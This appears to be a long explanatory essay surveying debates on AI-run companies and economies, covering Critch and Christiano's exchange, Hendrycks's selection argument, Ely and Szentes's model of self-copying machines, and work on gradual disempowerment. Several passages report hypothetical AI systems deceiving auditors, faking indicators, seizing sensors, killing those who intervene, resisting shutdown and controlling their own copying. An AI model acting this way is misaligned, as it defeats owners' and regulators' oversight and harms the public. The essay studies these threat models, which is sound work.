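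Christiano went through the story looking for the decision that goes wrong. He argued that a loyal automated chief executive would explain what was happening when board members began to worry, and that loyal machines would work as hard to secure food and oxygen when they ran short as they had worked to build factories. The companies in the story do neither. Christiano took this as evidence that their agents were misaligned in the ordinary way, and he thought Critch had said so almost openly by describing their objectives as unreadable. He added that if Critch's argument worked for loyal machines, it should work equally well for people trading with each other, yet he thought most of what people make does eventually turn into things they want.

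Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. Even a nearly perfect value of 0.9999, multiplied by itself a million times, is close to zero. As with Alexander's chain of a hundred suppliers, this matters only if the errors accumulate and nobody corrects them. Critch then explained why people might stop correcting them. At first the board meets regularly with the automated chief executive, which keeps the company close to what the board wants but slows it down. The board tells the chief executive to act without the meetings. The chief executive warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would prefer all boards to keep the meetings, but if only one did, its company would fall behind.

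Christiano did not accept that such a system was aligned. An agent that behaves well only while someone is checking, and otherwise takes actions it knows will lead to its owner's death, is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. Critch could say that the agent was following its latest instruction. Much therefore depends on what the board gives up when it stops the meetings. A loyal agent can act first and report later, with little loss of speed, and can pick out the few decisions its owners would most want to hear about. An agent whose loyalty depends on constant correction would drift without it.

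Another participant in the exchange suggested that the two men disagreed about how much work these checks take. If a small team can do one in a couple of days, a company that skips it is only slightly misaligned to begin with. If a check takes as much work as training the system did, the company was never under much control. Suppose a company makes 10,000 decisions a day. Spending one minute reading each would take about 167 hours, a full day's work for 21 people. Reading one in a hundred would take less than two hours and would catch common mistakes, but would probably miss rare ones and any that an agent had hidden.

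### Machines that make everything look good

A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which describes similar events but gives a different cause for the failure. In the story, machine-learning systems run factories, choose investments and design weapons. At first people understand roughly what is going on. As the systems grow more complicated, people judge them by results: whether the investment account grows, whether customers like the product, whether the city is safe in a war game.

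Some systems cheat. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output to report false quarterly earnings. In a war game, defensive drones let the enemy take a city, then corrupt the city's communications so that everything still looks fine. People sensibly respond by penalising any result that later turns out to be false, auditing the auditors and installing more cameras. The systems learn to avoid anything that people might discover and dislike, even months later.

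This works until people can no longer follow what the cameras and audits are checking. Most factories now make parts for other factories, and only another AI system can tell whether one of them is building consumer goods or weapons. People train some AI watchdogs to find danger, and those always find it, while others always reassure them. In the end the systems take over the sensors and data centres, feed them images of good news so that every indicator looks perfect, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

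Christiano attributes the damage to what each machine aims for, rather than to interactions among machines that are trying to help. Each one looks for a plan that people will judge to be good in hindsight, whether or not it gives them what they actually want. Competition explains why people in the story use these systems even though they can't trust them. No country will stop the boom alone for fear of military weakness, and investors don't want to miss out.

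Christiano's story, which he did not offer as his forecast, assumes that alignment is harder and that society handles AI more competently than he expected. He placed it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each assumption. He also expected people to have more time to solve the problem than the roughly three years the story centres on. His earlier post *What failure looks like* described a similar slow catastrophe, in which machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure.

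The story raises a difficulty for Christiano's own reply to Critch. Shareholders can keep a company loyal only if they can recognise disloyalty, and dividends and rising share prices are the kind of measurement that the machines in the story learn to satisfy. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano noted that people who deploy an AI system today often have to understand it quite well, but that they may automate this work too. A board that asks one AI whether to trust another still has to decide whether to trust the AI it asked. Christiano would agree, which is why he wanted researchers to solve alignment first. Critch expected technology companies to put great effort into alignment anyway, because they want their products to work, so he thought an additional researcher would do more good by studying how companies and countries could reach agreements. Christiano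 was less sure of the incentive. A system that keeps the board happy and passes every audit people can understand will sell well, whether or not it is loyal.

### What it costs to serve people

Critch's story requires companies that protect people to lose ground to companies that don't. Christiano thought they would lose it very slowly. He estimated that if the average owner reinvests 99% of her income and another reinvests only 95%, the second owner's share of the world falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to saving, the share falls by only about a third. Keeping everyone safe and comfortable would take a tiny part of such an economy. Taxes already move far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little.

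A simpler case shows how slowly a small difference in growth rates separates two companies that start at the same size. One grows 10% a year, and the other grows 9% because it gives up one percentage point of growth to avoid harming people. After *t* years, the first is (1.10/1.09)^*t* times as large as the second.

| Years | Size of the faster company (start = 1) | Size of the careful company (start = 1) | Careful company as a share of the faster one |
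|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 91% |
| 50 | 117 | 74 | 63% |
| 100 | 13,781 | 5,529 | 40% |

After a century the careful company is less than half the size of its rival, but it has grown to over 5,000 times its original size and is in little danger of disappearing. If the two companies were the whole market, the careful company's share would take about 500 years to fall to 1%.

The result changes if the faster company has to pay for the harm it does. If damages reduce its growth to 8.5%, the careful company is about 26% larger after 50 years. Buyers can have the same effect by paying more for the careful company's goods, if they can tell the difference and the extra revenue adds at least one percentage point to its growth. Owners who accept 9% growth do not close the gap, but they can keep the company going as long as it makes a profit and they refuse to sell it to someone who would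 change its policy.

Other changes to the example favour Critch. If AI-run companies grew at these rates every month instead of every year, the hundred-year result would take a little over eight years. The example also assumes that both companies charge the same price and that the careful one pays for its restraint out of profit. If restraint instead raises the cost of a loaf from 2 to 2.02, the rival sells at 2 and every buyer takes the cheapest loaf, the careful baker loses all her customers at once over a 1% difference. Christiano's argument is therefore strongest where owners have profits to spend as they like, and much weaker where competition has removed those profits and the cheapest way of making the product causes the harm.

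Critch agreed that supporting people would cost very little in the long run, but he worried about the early years. In his example, two cultures both want to preserve human values, but a group that cares only about efficiency forms inside one of them. The group gains a little ground, but not enough to alarm regulators. The other culture wants to keep up, and the easiest way is to copy the group or invest in it. In the two-company case, the careful company's owners would put their savings into the faster company and so fund the growth of the practice they wanted to avoid.

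Christiano asked what made the efficient group better at gaining influence if people with other values could also invest patiently. Critch answered that groups with simple, shared aims find it easier to cooperate, and that "produce more" is a simpler aim than "look after people". Christiano wanted an example. American and Chinese manufacturers might both want to make more of some product, but an American company that gave its methods to Chinese rivals for free would lose money, and the market would select against it. Critch suggested that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less when both gained from it. That is possible, but loyal companies could make the same deal, so it gives no special advantage to companies that ignore people.

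Even if the careful company survives, it doesn't protect people from the faster one. If the faster company's harm grows in proportion to its size, that harm will be 117 times as great after 50 years. The careful company can't restore the drinking water people have lost, even if it has a large share of the market.

### People who hold no shares

So far Christiano's question concerns shareholders, and a company can serve them well while harming everyone else. One reader of the exchange noted that a company can also raise its share price in ways that harm the shareholders themselves. It might poison the town where they live, exploit them as customers, or ruin a rival in which they also hold shares.

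The outcome can still be bad when companies avoid that mistake and count every effect on their own shareholders. Suppose a country has a million people and a hundred companies, each owned by a different 1,000 of those people. Each company can switch to a process that each year earns its shareholders $1 million and does $50 million of damage, spread evenly over the population at $50 each. The company's own shareholders bear only $50,000 of the damage, so they are $950,000 better off, and a perfectly loyal agent makes the switch. Once all hundred companies have switched, everyone in the country loses $5,000 a year, and each shareholder gains $1,000. Everyone is worse off, even though each company has served its owners as well as it could, given what the others did.

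This has the same structure as Alexander's fish farms. It also answers the narrow version of Christiano's question, because a loyal company can use its resources in a way that leaves its own shareholders worse off in the end, if most of the harm to them comes from other companies. Christiano could fairly reply that loyal agents would see the problem, tell their owners and look for an agreement.

The outcome also depends on who owns the companies. If the same 100,000 people held equal stakes in all hundred, each company's use of the new process would earn them $1 million but cost them $5 million, a tenth of the damage, so a company loyal to its owners would refuse it. But if the damage fell only on the 900,000 people without shares, no owner would have a selfish reason to stop it, whether they owned part of one company or of all of them. Oxygen is easier to protect than farmland or drinking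 water, because owners breathe the same air as everyone else, while rich owners can buy enough land and water for themselves and leave others without.

People without shares have some protection as customers and workers, as long as companies need their money or their labour. In Critch's story they lose their jobs early and live on cheap goods until the companies no longer need to please them. Christiano thought the complaint that markets serve owners and managers better than ordinary workers was important, but separate from whether companies fail their shareholders. It is a large part of the social alignment of AI-run companies, because solving owner alignment would still leave non-owners dependent on the law, taxes and the owners' goodwill.

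### Can the companies agree to stop?

By the end of the exchange, Critch was describing his story as a failure of bargaining. In the story, all the boards dislike what is happening and none can stop alone, so they need an agreement. Christiano granted that an aligned system does not automatically bargain well, but they disagreed about whether people had to solve this problem in advance.

Several participants thought loyal AIs could solve the problem. If many automated chief executives could see where the economy was heading, each would have reason to warn its board and propose terms to the others. They might be much better than people at designing an agreement and checking that everyone kept it. Critch thought they would bargain successfully over simple aims such as output but fail over complicated ones such as human values. He also mentioned competition law as an obstacle. An agreement among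 rivals to slow down or produce less can look just like a cartel and may well raise prices.

One commenter offered a case that seems to support Critch. Two systems each give 90% of their weight to human values and 10% to controlling resources. Each has learned to choose its best response to the other, and they end up in a contest for resources that makes the earth uninhabitable. Either system alone would have looked almost aligned. But the commenter doubted that very capable systems would be this bad at bargaining, because an agent that cannot make deals is usually worse at acquiring resources too. A system that acted only on what people would approve of wouldn't enter such a contest.

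Another participant argued that governments could impose the agreement if the companies could not reach one themselves. The participant pointed out that the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of over $130 trillion, so a few governments could force companies to slow down and could afford the cost. These governments had regulated companies and invaded small countries for much weaker reasons than human extinction, and they had so far avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. In this view, if their AI advisers were loyal and did not lie to them, leaders would learn of the danger to themselves in time to prevent the production web.

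Critch was less confident. He put the chance at 10% or more that, within this century, two or more cultures would each keep loosening their control over technology until humanity died out against its will. He put the chance of a single power taking over the world at about 3% at most. These were personal estimates, not based on a model, and he said both had fallen over the previous three years as computer scientists discussed the dangers more openly and governments pressed to regulate the industry. The participant who trusted governments said his argument depends on the great powers staying far stronger than anyone they might need to restrain. It could fail if AI let small companies or countries match them before they acted.

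## The first economic model: can prices remove machines that serve themselves?

Critch and Christiano disagreed about whether companies that care only about growth would displace the others, and they argued from stories and rough estimates. Two years later, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI researcher Hendrycks (2023) gave a general reason to expect such displacement. He applied Alchian's comparison with natural selection to the AI agents themselves and concluded that the agents that spread furthest would probably be selfish. Later that year, two economists put a related idea into a model that can be used to check whether market prices could stop such agents from spreading.

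### Which agents spread?

Hendrycks started from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes. Companies will adapt AI agents to different tasks and give them different limits, so the agents will differ. Developers reuse code, data and designs from earlier versions and imitate their rivals, so later agents will resemble earlier ones. And companies will make more copies of the agents that work best.

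The three conditions do not determine which traits spread. For that, Hendrycks pointed to the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes. If copying is exact, the change in one round is

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) / w̄

where *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of copies each individual leaves, and a bar marks an average. Suppose half of all business agents work under the rule "never break the law" and the other half under "don't get caught breaking the law", a pair of rules that Hendrycks used as an example. If companies make 1.1 copies of each agent with the looser rule and 1 copy of each agent with the strict one, the looser rule's share rises from 50% to 52.4% in a round. If fines and lost customers cut the 1.1 to 0.9, its share falls to 47.4%. The same equation covers both cases, so the argument depends on which number is right.

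Hendrycks expected the looser rule to win because an agent that follows it can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and can also break the law on the rare occasions when this pays and nobody will find out. He expected other traits to spread for similar reasons. An agent that only appears useful to its owner may sell as well as one that is useful, and an agent that is hard to switch off stays in service longer. He called such traits selfish because of their effects, without assuming that the agent intends anything.

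In Hendrycks's argument, competition makes companies choose the most effective agents and stop checking them. In one of his examples, a company's AI writes good advertisements for a year from detailed human instructions. The company then finds it more efficient to ask simply for a new campaign, and later gives the AI a bank account and the power to hire and dismiss people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, describes how competition for users' attention leads to a "survival of the most addictive". Hendrycks granted that unselfish agents might spread best, or that people might always control which agents spread, but he thought both unlikely unless people worked to bring them about.

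### Breeding or wild evolution?

Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's three conditions: dogs differ, puppies resemble their parents, and breeders decide which dogs have puppies. Dogs that bite people are often killed or kept from breeding, so over many generations selection has favoured obedience and produced many gentle animals. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks on this example. They argue that he used the broad meaning of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then drew conclusions that hold only for the blind selection found in the wild.

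The difference is who controls reproduction. People at AI companies decide which systems to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with other models. Boudry and Friederich claimed only that selection does not by itself lead to selfishness. They did not claim that human control makes AI safe, since breeders have also produced fighting dogs and an army could breed lethal machines.

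A clever AI might work out what its breeders are looking for and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich answered that this argument is circular, because such an AI would already have to be selfish. Selection could produce that selfishness only if it built up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it, and Boudry and Friederich knew of no compelling reason to expect this. But breeders can select only on what they can observe. If a slightly selfish system usually passes the same tests as an unselfish one, selfishness can build up without any intention to deceive, and the economists' model describes a way for this to happen.

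Competition between companies makes the reply harder to apply, because a company that breeds cautiously may lose customers to one that doesn't. Boudry and Friederich concluded that competition doesn't have to erode safety where consumer preferences, regulation and liability all favour safety. Airlines, for example, compete hard, but flying has become much safer because passengers care about their safety. Security failures before the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie led to large legal settlements and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer over the decades.

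The aviation example works because the people who buy the tickets are the people who die in a crash. When the harm is unpriced, as with the smoky bakery, buyers select for the wrong trait, and protection has to come from the regulation and liability on Boudry and Friederich's list. The two sides are closer on this point than their titles suggest, since Hendrycks also used aviation and credited the American regulator, which approves new aircraft before they fly.

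Boudry and Friederich also considered whether modern AI is too opaque for anyone to breed it deliberately. They pointed out that farmers bred plants for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. Some results were bad, including poisonous potatoes, but people still chose which plants to keep. This is a fair answer as long as the bad trait shows up in time, as a potato's poison does when someone eats it.

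The comparison with breeding has a more serious problem when AI agents run the company. The agents make all the operating decisions. If these include which AI models to run, how many copies to pay for and when to replace them, the agents control reproduction. Boudry and Friederich use control of reproduction to tell domesticated populations from feral ones, and they agreed with Hendrycks that AI systems copying themselves and competing without human supervision would be a grave danger. Owners could keep their company on the domesticated side by reserving the choice of models for themselves, but a person would then have to make one more decision.

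The dispute has continued. *Evolvable AI*, published by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in April 2026, makes much the same distinction. It separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. The paper says AI capable of real evolution might emerge soon, and Müller told the Hungarian research network HUN-REN that it would be "particularly hard to control". Boudry, in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), thought such a scenario was further off. Neither side doubts that selection can shape AI agents in whatever direction a market rewards. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) reports an experiment in which populations of language-model agents diverged when one market rewarded accuracy and another rewarded low computing costs.

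### An economy of machines that make machines

In a market, buyers determine which kinds of machine spread, and buyers want profit. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) asked whether that motive is enough to keep self-serving machines rare. In their model, machines work for companies that people own. The machines do not compete with people for jobs or plot against anyone, and the only possible problem is how they divide what they produce.

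The economy has two inputs, hardware *H* and electricity *E*. The supply of electricity is fixed at 1 because natural resources are limited. Together the inputs produce an output *F*(*H*, *E*), and each unit of output can become either a new machine or goods for people. Machines last for one round of production. To keep going, the economy has to set aside *H* units of output to replace its machines, so people can consume

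*C* = *F*(*H*, 1) − *H*.

Consumption is greatest when the last machine adds exactly one unit of output, enough to replace itself. Each machine before that one adds more output than its replacement uses, and any machine after it would add less.

The rest of this section uses the formula *F* = 4*HE*/(*H* + *E*) as an illustration, which does not come from Ely and Szentes and does not meet all their conditions. For example, they assume that the output added by each extra unit of an input rises without limit as the amount of that input approaches zero, but in this formula a small amount of hardware adds at most 4 times its own amount to *F*. The steps below do not need that condition.

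With *E* = 1, output is 4*H*/(*H* + 1). In the efficient economy, one machine produces 2 units of output, of which 1 replaces the machine and 1 goes to people. Two machines produce 2.67, of which people get 0.67. Three machines produce 3, which is 50% more than the efficient economy, but all of it goes into replacing the machines, so people get nothing.

Ely and Szentes then put an AI in charge of each machine. An AI of type *h* uses the first *h* units of output to make new machines and passes the rest to people. It loads its own program onto every machine it makes, so the new machines have the same type. The company controls only the machine's electricity, which it can cut off entirely. In the efficient economy, every machine has type 1. Each receives 1 unit of electricity, produces 2 units of output, makes one copy of itself and leaves 1 unit for people. A machine of type 1.1 with the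 same electricity makes 1.1 copies and leaves 0.9 units for people.

Now suppose that a copying error turns a few machines into type 1.1. If they receive as much electricity as the others, their numbers grow by 10% a round while the others only replace themselves. A minority that starts at 1% of all machines begins with odds of 1 to 99, and the odds improve by a factor of 1.1 each round. They become even in the 49th round, so in about 50 rounds the self-promoting machines make up more than half of the stock. Ely and Szentes call an equilibrium evolutionarily stable if no such minority can spread in it. (An equilibrium here is a set of prices at which companies maximise profit, earn just a normal return and sell everything they make.)

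### What buyers can do when they understand the machine

Ely and Szentes first assume that everyone can read a machine's type but nobody can change it, so each type has its own price. They prove in their first theorem that the efficient economy can be stable under these conditions. The proof uses a price of 1 for machines of type 1 or below and a price of 0 for machines above type 1.

In the illustration, electricity costs 1 per unit. A company with a type 1 machine pays 1 for the machine and 1 for electricity, then sells the new machine for 1 and the goods for 1, earning a normal return. A company with a type 1.1 machine pays nothing for it but cannot sell the copies. It would spend 1 on electricity to produce goods worth 0.9, and no other amount of electricity does better than none, so the company leaves the machine unplugged and the type dies out. This works even if nobody cares about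 the public, because the company wants to avoid losing 0.1.

The theorem shows that such prices exist, but not that a market will reach them. If every machine sold for 1 whatever its type, a type 1.1 machine would earn 1.1 from its copies and 0.9 from its goods, the same total of 2 as an efficient machine. Companies would be willing to run it, and it would spread even if everybody knew its type. Ely and Szentes point out this case. So knowing a machine's type protects people only if buyers also expect other buyers to refuse the machine.

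In the opposite case, nobody can tell the types apart. All machines sell at one price and get the same electricity, so any type above 1 can spread through the efficient economy. By the second theorem, this equilibrium is never stable. The only stable equilibrium is the economy in which machines make only machines. In the illustration, it has three machines, each with a third of a unit of electricity and an output of exactly 1. No type can copy itself faster, because a machine's copies cannot exceed its total output. A type that gave people a tenth of its output would leave only 0.9 copies and shrink by 10% a round, so generous machines cannot spread through this economy as selfish ones spread through the efficient one.

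In this equilibrium, machines and electricity have a price of zero. People still own everything, but it earns them nothing. The equilibrium resembles the loop of steel and mining robots that Alexander imagined in 2016. It avoids his objection that nobody would fund such a loop, because each company keeps supplying electricity to machines that look like all the others.

### Why small deviations get through

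Real buyers know something about what they are buying. In the third and most important case, buyers see a reading of how many machines the producer made, with an error *X* between −*a* and *a*. Efficient machines always make one copy, so their readings lie between 1 − *a* and 1 + *a*. A machine whose type *h* is above 1 sometimes gives a reading over 1 + *a*. Buyers who see such a reading can be certain that the producer is not efficient.

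Ely and Szentes take the harshest possible response, in which buyers destroy every new machine that comes with such a reading. If *G*(*x*) is the probability that the error is no greater than *x*, then the self-promoting type multiplies each round by at least

*h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*).

The first factor is the number of copies and the second is the chance that they pass. At *h* = 1 the product is 1. Whether a slightly selfish machine spreads depends on the product's slope there, which is *G*(*a*) − *g*(*a*), where *g* is the density of the error (how common errors of a given size are). *G*(*a*) is 1 because the error never exceeds *a*. If the density is continuous, it falls to 0 at the edge of the range, so *g*(*a*) is 0, the slope is 1, and some type just above 1 always spreads.

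Suppose, for example, that the largest error is 0.1 and that errors follow a triangular distribution, becoming steadily rarer towards the edges of the range. A machine making 1 + *d* copies then has a 50*d*² chance of giving an impossible reading, as long as *d* is no more than 0.1.

| Extra copies per round | Chance of an impossible reading | Growth factor per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 1.00095 |
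| 1% | 0.5% | 1.00495 |
| 2% | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 5% | 12.5% | 0.919 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.55 |

The type that took over half the stock in 50 rounds now loses almost half its numbers in each round, but the type with 1% extra copies spreads. Halving the extra copying halves the gain but cuts the penalty to a quarter, so the gain is always greater than the penalty when the deviation is small enough. Economists call the gain first-order and the penalty second-order.

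Better measurement stops more of the self-serving machines from spreading, but not all of them. If the largest error is 0.01, machines with 0.02% or more extra copies die out, but those with 0.01% still spread. The third theorem therefore holds however precise the readings are, as long as they are not perfect. The efficient economy is unstable, and the only stable one leaves people nothing to consume. In this model, a nearly transparent market does not behave nearly as well as a transparent one, contrary to what many economists would expect.

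The result depends heavily on how the measurement errors are distributed. Suppose instead that every error between −0.1 and 0.1 is equally likely. A machine with 1% extra copies then gives an impossible reading 5% of the time, and its numbers shrink by about 4% a round. No other type spreads either, so destroying the flagged machines would be enough to protect the efficient economy. The theorem excludes this case by requiring a continuous density. That requirement is reasonable, because measurement errors usually become rarer towards the extremes, but it makes the outcome for people depend on how often honest machines give readings close to the impossible range.

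A type that deviates only slightly can do great damage if it spreads. If every machine made 1.01 copies and owners plugged all of them in, the stock would grow by 1% a round, from one machine to nearly three in about 110 rounds. Each machine would get less electricity but still make its copies first, so consumption would drop from 0.99 to nothing. If owners scrapped the surplus machines, they could keep the 0.99. Ely and Szentes rule this out in their main analysis, though they state in a note that allowing scrapping at no cost would leave the results qualitatively the same. The likely reason is that scrapping limits the damage from one type but doesn't protect against the next, which might make 1.02 copies.

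The theorems also cover only where the economy can settle, not how it gets there. Ely and Szentes show that a tiny minority starts to grow while prices stay the same. They do not analyze what happens once it is large enough to change prices, when companies might begin to behave differently.

### Would an AI-run company meet the assumptions?

Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2023 post on an economics blog, named after the draft, welcomed finally having a model of such claims and proposed three changes to it. The first was to let costs rise with production, which would make it harder for machines to keep multiplying. The fixed supply of electricity already has some of this effect. In the illustration, output per machine falls from 2 to 1 as the number of machines rises from one to three. But copying stops only when nothing is left for people,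 so rising costs would help if they fell on self-copying in particular.

A second proposal was to give people better contracts. In the model, people can only destroy a machine they catch. A contract could not motivate the machines, which have no wishes, but it could require a seller to pay the buyer damages. If damages were 100 times the value of a machine, a machine with 1% extra copies would cost its seller 0.5 a round on average, far more than the extra copies are worth. A machine with 0.01% extra copies would cost its seller only 0.00005, for a gain of 0.0001. Larger penalties shrink the range of profitable deviations, which may be enough in practice. The third proposal was to consider machines that multiply at the expense of other machines, in which case people might lose much less.

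**Machines that copy their own type.** Most companies do not make the software they run. An AI-run bakery buys its agents from a developer, and if it opens a second shop, it installs the developer's current version. A buyer can also catch copying errors easily by comparing a program with an approved original bit by bit, without understanding what the program does. The assumption fits better where AI systems train their successors, because each new version is meant to differ from the last and there is no original to compare it with. Ely and Szentes had in mind both this use of AI and robots that build robots. An AI-run company would meet the assumption if its agents chose or trained their own replacements, but not if the owners or an outside developer kept that choice.

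In a looser version that applies to almost any company, the type *h* can stand for the share of its earnings that a company reinvests before it pays anyone. The agents of an AI-run company could decide that share, and new branches would inherit the policy along with the software. Christiano's comparison of owners with different saving rates depended on much the same share.

**The model has no audits or recalls.** Buyers look at each reading once and ignore any within the normal range. They believe that all machines in the market are efficient, so a reading of 1.09 does not lower the price, even if self-promoting machines produce it more often. A buyer who kept records would do much better. With errors of the size used in the table, they could average 1,000 readings from one line of machines and detect 1% extra copying beyond reasonable doubt.

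Recalling whole lines of machines would work even better. An impossible reading proves that the machine's whole line is faulty, but buyers in the model destroy only the machines that came with that reading. A line of 1,000 machines with 1% extra copies has less than a 1% chance of getting through a round without an impossible reading. If people knew which machines belonged to that line and scrapped them all, the line would almost never grow large. Lines with much smaller deviations could still avoid a recall for a long time.

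Companies today do not meet this assumption, because they face auditors, tax inspectors and product recalls. An AI-run company under the same rules would not meet it either, but it might if AI systems also did the auditing. In Christiano's 2021 story, the factories collude with their auditors, so the records would show whatever the factories needed.

People in the model own the companies and the electricity. They prefer to consume more, but they cannot act together when consumption falls, and a single company has little reason to act alone. At a price of 1 per machine, a company that runs a type 1.1 machine takes in 2, the same as its neighbour, so its accounts look normal. The loss appears only in the economy as a whole, which has more machines and fewer goods.

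A real owner would eventually ask why her company keeps growing but never pays her, though perhaps only after years of reinvestment. She would then need the power to act. Ely and Szentes leave the electricity under human control and call this the best case for people. In an AI-run company, the agents would buy the electricity too, so the owner could no longer unplug one machine. She could replace the agents or close the company, but she might not take such a bigger step over a shortfall of 1%.

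**Unlimited time.** The theorem does not distinguish between fast and slow invasions, but the difference matters to people. With a largest error of 0.1, the most successful type in the illustration gains about 0.5% a round and needs around 930 rounds to grow from 1% of the stock to half. With a largest error of 0.01, it gains at most about 0.005% a round and needs around 92,000 rounds. Readings ten times as precise therefore make the invasion about a hundred times slower. Even imperfect transparency can delay the invasion for a long time, although the efficient economy remains unstable in the technical sense.

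How long 930 rounds take depends on the length of a round. If a round is the working life of a computer, say four years, they take about 3,700 years, and people would have many chances to step in. If a round is a daily update in which the software chooses its own successor, they take about two and a half years. Hendrycks thought generations of AI might one day pass in minutes. An AI-run company that has to build or buy new hardware for every copy cannot come near that speed, but one that only has to rent more computing power could come much closer.

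## Companies without staff and an economy without wages: the debate of 2025

The self-promoting machines in Ely and Szentes's model spread because buyers fail to notice them. Companies would also have good reasons to copy AI agents openly, as fast as they could afford to. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel set out these reasons in early 2025 in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. At about the same time, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) asked in *Gradual Disempowerment* what would happen to people in an economy where companies hardly needed them.

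### A company that can copy itself

Patel assumed AI that can do almost anything a person can, so his essay describes a possible future company. He was 25% sure that the description was roughly right.

Hiring limits how fast an ordinary company can grow, because good engineers are scarce and take years to train. A company that has trained one excellent AI engineer can run a thousand copies for the price of the computing power. It can also afford much deeper training. If teaching an agent everything about one trade costs $10 million, the cost spread over 10,000 copies is $1,000 each. The company could also copy a team that works well together and assign the copies to different projects at the same time.

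Patel expected copying to change management even more. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees, so he depends on some 30,000 middle managers and on reports that leave most things out. An AI chief executive could fill all those posts with copies of itself, which would plan every product, check every change to the software and answer every customer. A central version would then absorb what the copies had learned. If the copy in one shop found out why customers were returning a product, the copies in every other shop could know the same day.

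A whole company could be copied too. Patel took up a question from the writer Gwern Branwen, who had asked why no exceptional company had ever cloned itself and taken over every industry. Branwen's answer was that companies consist of people, and nobody can copy people, so a new branch never quite acquires the habits that made the old one successful. A company run by AI could open an exact copy of itself in another city or another trade. Patel expected rivals to find it harder to imitate, because its trained models and private data would become its main advantage once anyone could obtain skilled labour.

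Every copy still needs computing power. Patel thought it might make sense for Google to spend $100 billion a year running its central AI manager, since a single good decision can be worth billions. Computing power would be scarce instead of skill, and a rich company could buy better decisions than a poor one.

Patel expected companies to grow much larger if coordination became this easy, since the difficulty of coordinating limits their size today. But he doubted that one company would take over the whole economy, because internal plans need an outside test, which profit and loss provide. A bakery chain that owns a flour mill can set any internal price it likes for flour. It discovers that the mill is wasteful only if independent mills sell flour for less. This test makes a company respond to what its buyers want, but a company that sells only to other AI-run companies can pass it without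 making anything a person wants.

Copies also share their mistakes. Suppose each of 100 shops has a 1% chance each year of making a ruinous mistake. If their managers err independently, one shop fails in an average year, and the chance that all of them fail is practically zero. If copies of a single agent run every shop and always err together, there is a 99% chance that no shop fails and a 1% chance that they all do. The average loss is the same, but only the second arrangement could realistically wipe out the company in a day. In *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history of automated companies, some researchers worry about events that could trigger such shared mistakes, and a few governments therefore support a variety of management software, while in other countries nearly everyone ends up using the same kind.

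Patel claimed that in a company staffed by copies of one AI agent, every employee would work only for the company's profit. This is true only if the original agent has that aim, because otherwise every copy would share the same wrong aim. In a note to the essay, he conceded that the conflict between managers and shareholders would get worse, because the AI managers would know everything about the company while the shareholders would know as little as they do now.

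### Boards that stop deciding

*Looking back from 2041* describes how the shareholders' representatives might lose control without anyone taking it from them. Staff first consult AI systems about everyday tasks. Managers rearrange the work so that software can do more of it, then ask other AI systems which tasks to automate next. For a while they watch the results closely and correct errors, until software can do most of the checking as well. Slow adopters cannot match their rivals' prices, and many go out of business in the later 2030s. By 2041 all but two small countries still require human directors, though only some still require human officers. But people in these posts increasingly leave much or all of their work to AI, and AI systems draw up the plans for most new companies.

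The directors may have sensible reasons for this. Suppose a board and its AI adviser disagree about 100 decisions, and the adviser is right about 70 of them. A board that always follows the advice gets 70 right, and one that always insists on its own view gets 30. A board that could tell which 30 cases to insist on would do better still. If it cannot tell, it does best by always following the advice, even though it knows that some of the advice is wrong.

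"Right" in this example means more profitable, because profit is what the board can check afterwards. Advice that raises profit by harming outsiders therefore counts as right. In the story, AI-run companies cause less harm of the kind that leads to lawsuits than the companies they replace, but unethical and sometimes illegal conduct is still common.

A reader of Patel's essay pointed out that an engineer whom Google replaces with AI has less to spend on the products of companies that buy Google's advertisements. The reader asked where demand would come from if every company replaced its workers with AI.

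### Why companies need people

Kulveit and colleagues based their economic argument on companies' dependence on people. A company does not have to care about people to serve them, as long as it cannot make money without them. At present, companies need people as workers and customers. In the United States, wages amount to about 60% of gross domestic product and household consumption to about 70%.

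The argument begins with competition. A company that replaces workers with cheaper AI lowers its costs, so its rivals must do the same or lose sales. The company can also expand an AI workforce much faster than a human one. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could learn the new tasks too.

Workers who leave can no longer influence the company by striking or refusing an order, and they lose their pay. Most families pay for nearly everything out of wages, so when wages fall as a share of total income, family spending falls as a share of total spending. Companies then earn more by selling to other companies and governments, which have a growing share of the money.

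People might still be better off than before. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people grow richer but control a shrinking part of the economy, and absolute disempowerment when they can no longer get what they need. A relative loss can become an absolute one even if incomes don't fall, when people and companies compete for something scarce. Suppose the supply of electricity cannot grow, and people and companies each spend 5 on it, so each side gets half. Some years later people spend 10 and companies spend 90. People now spend twice as much but get a tenth of the supply, which is a fifth of what they had. If companies can build more power stations, the price comes down, so the danger is greatest for things nobody can make more of, such as land.

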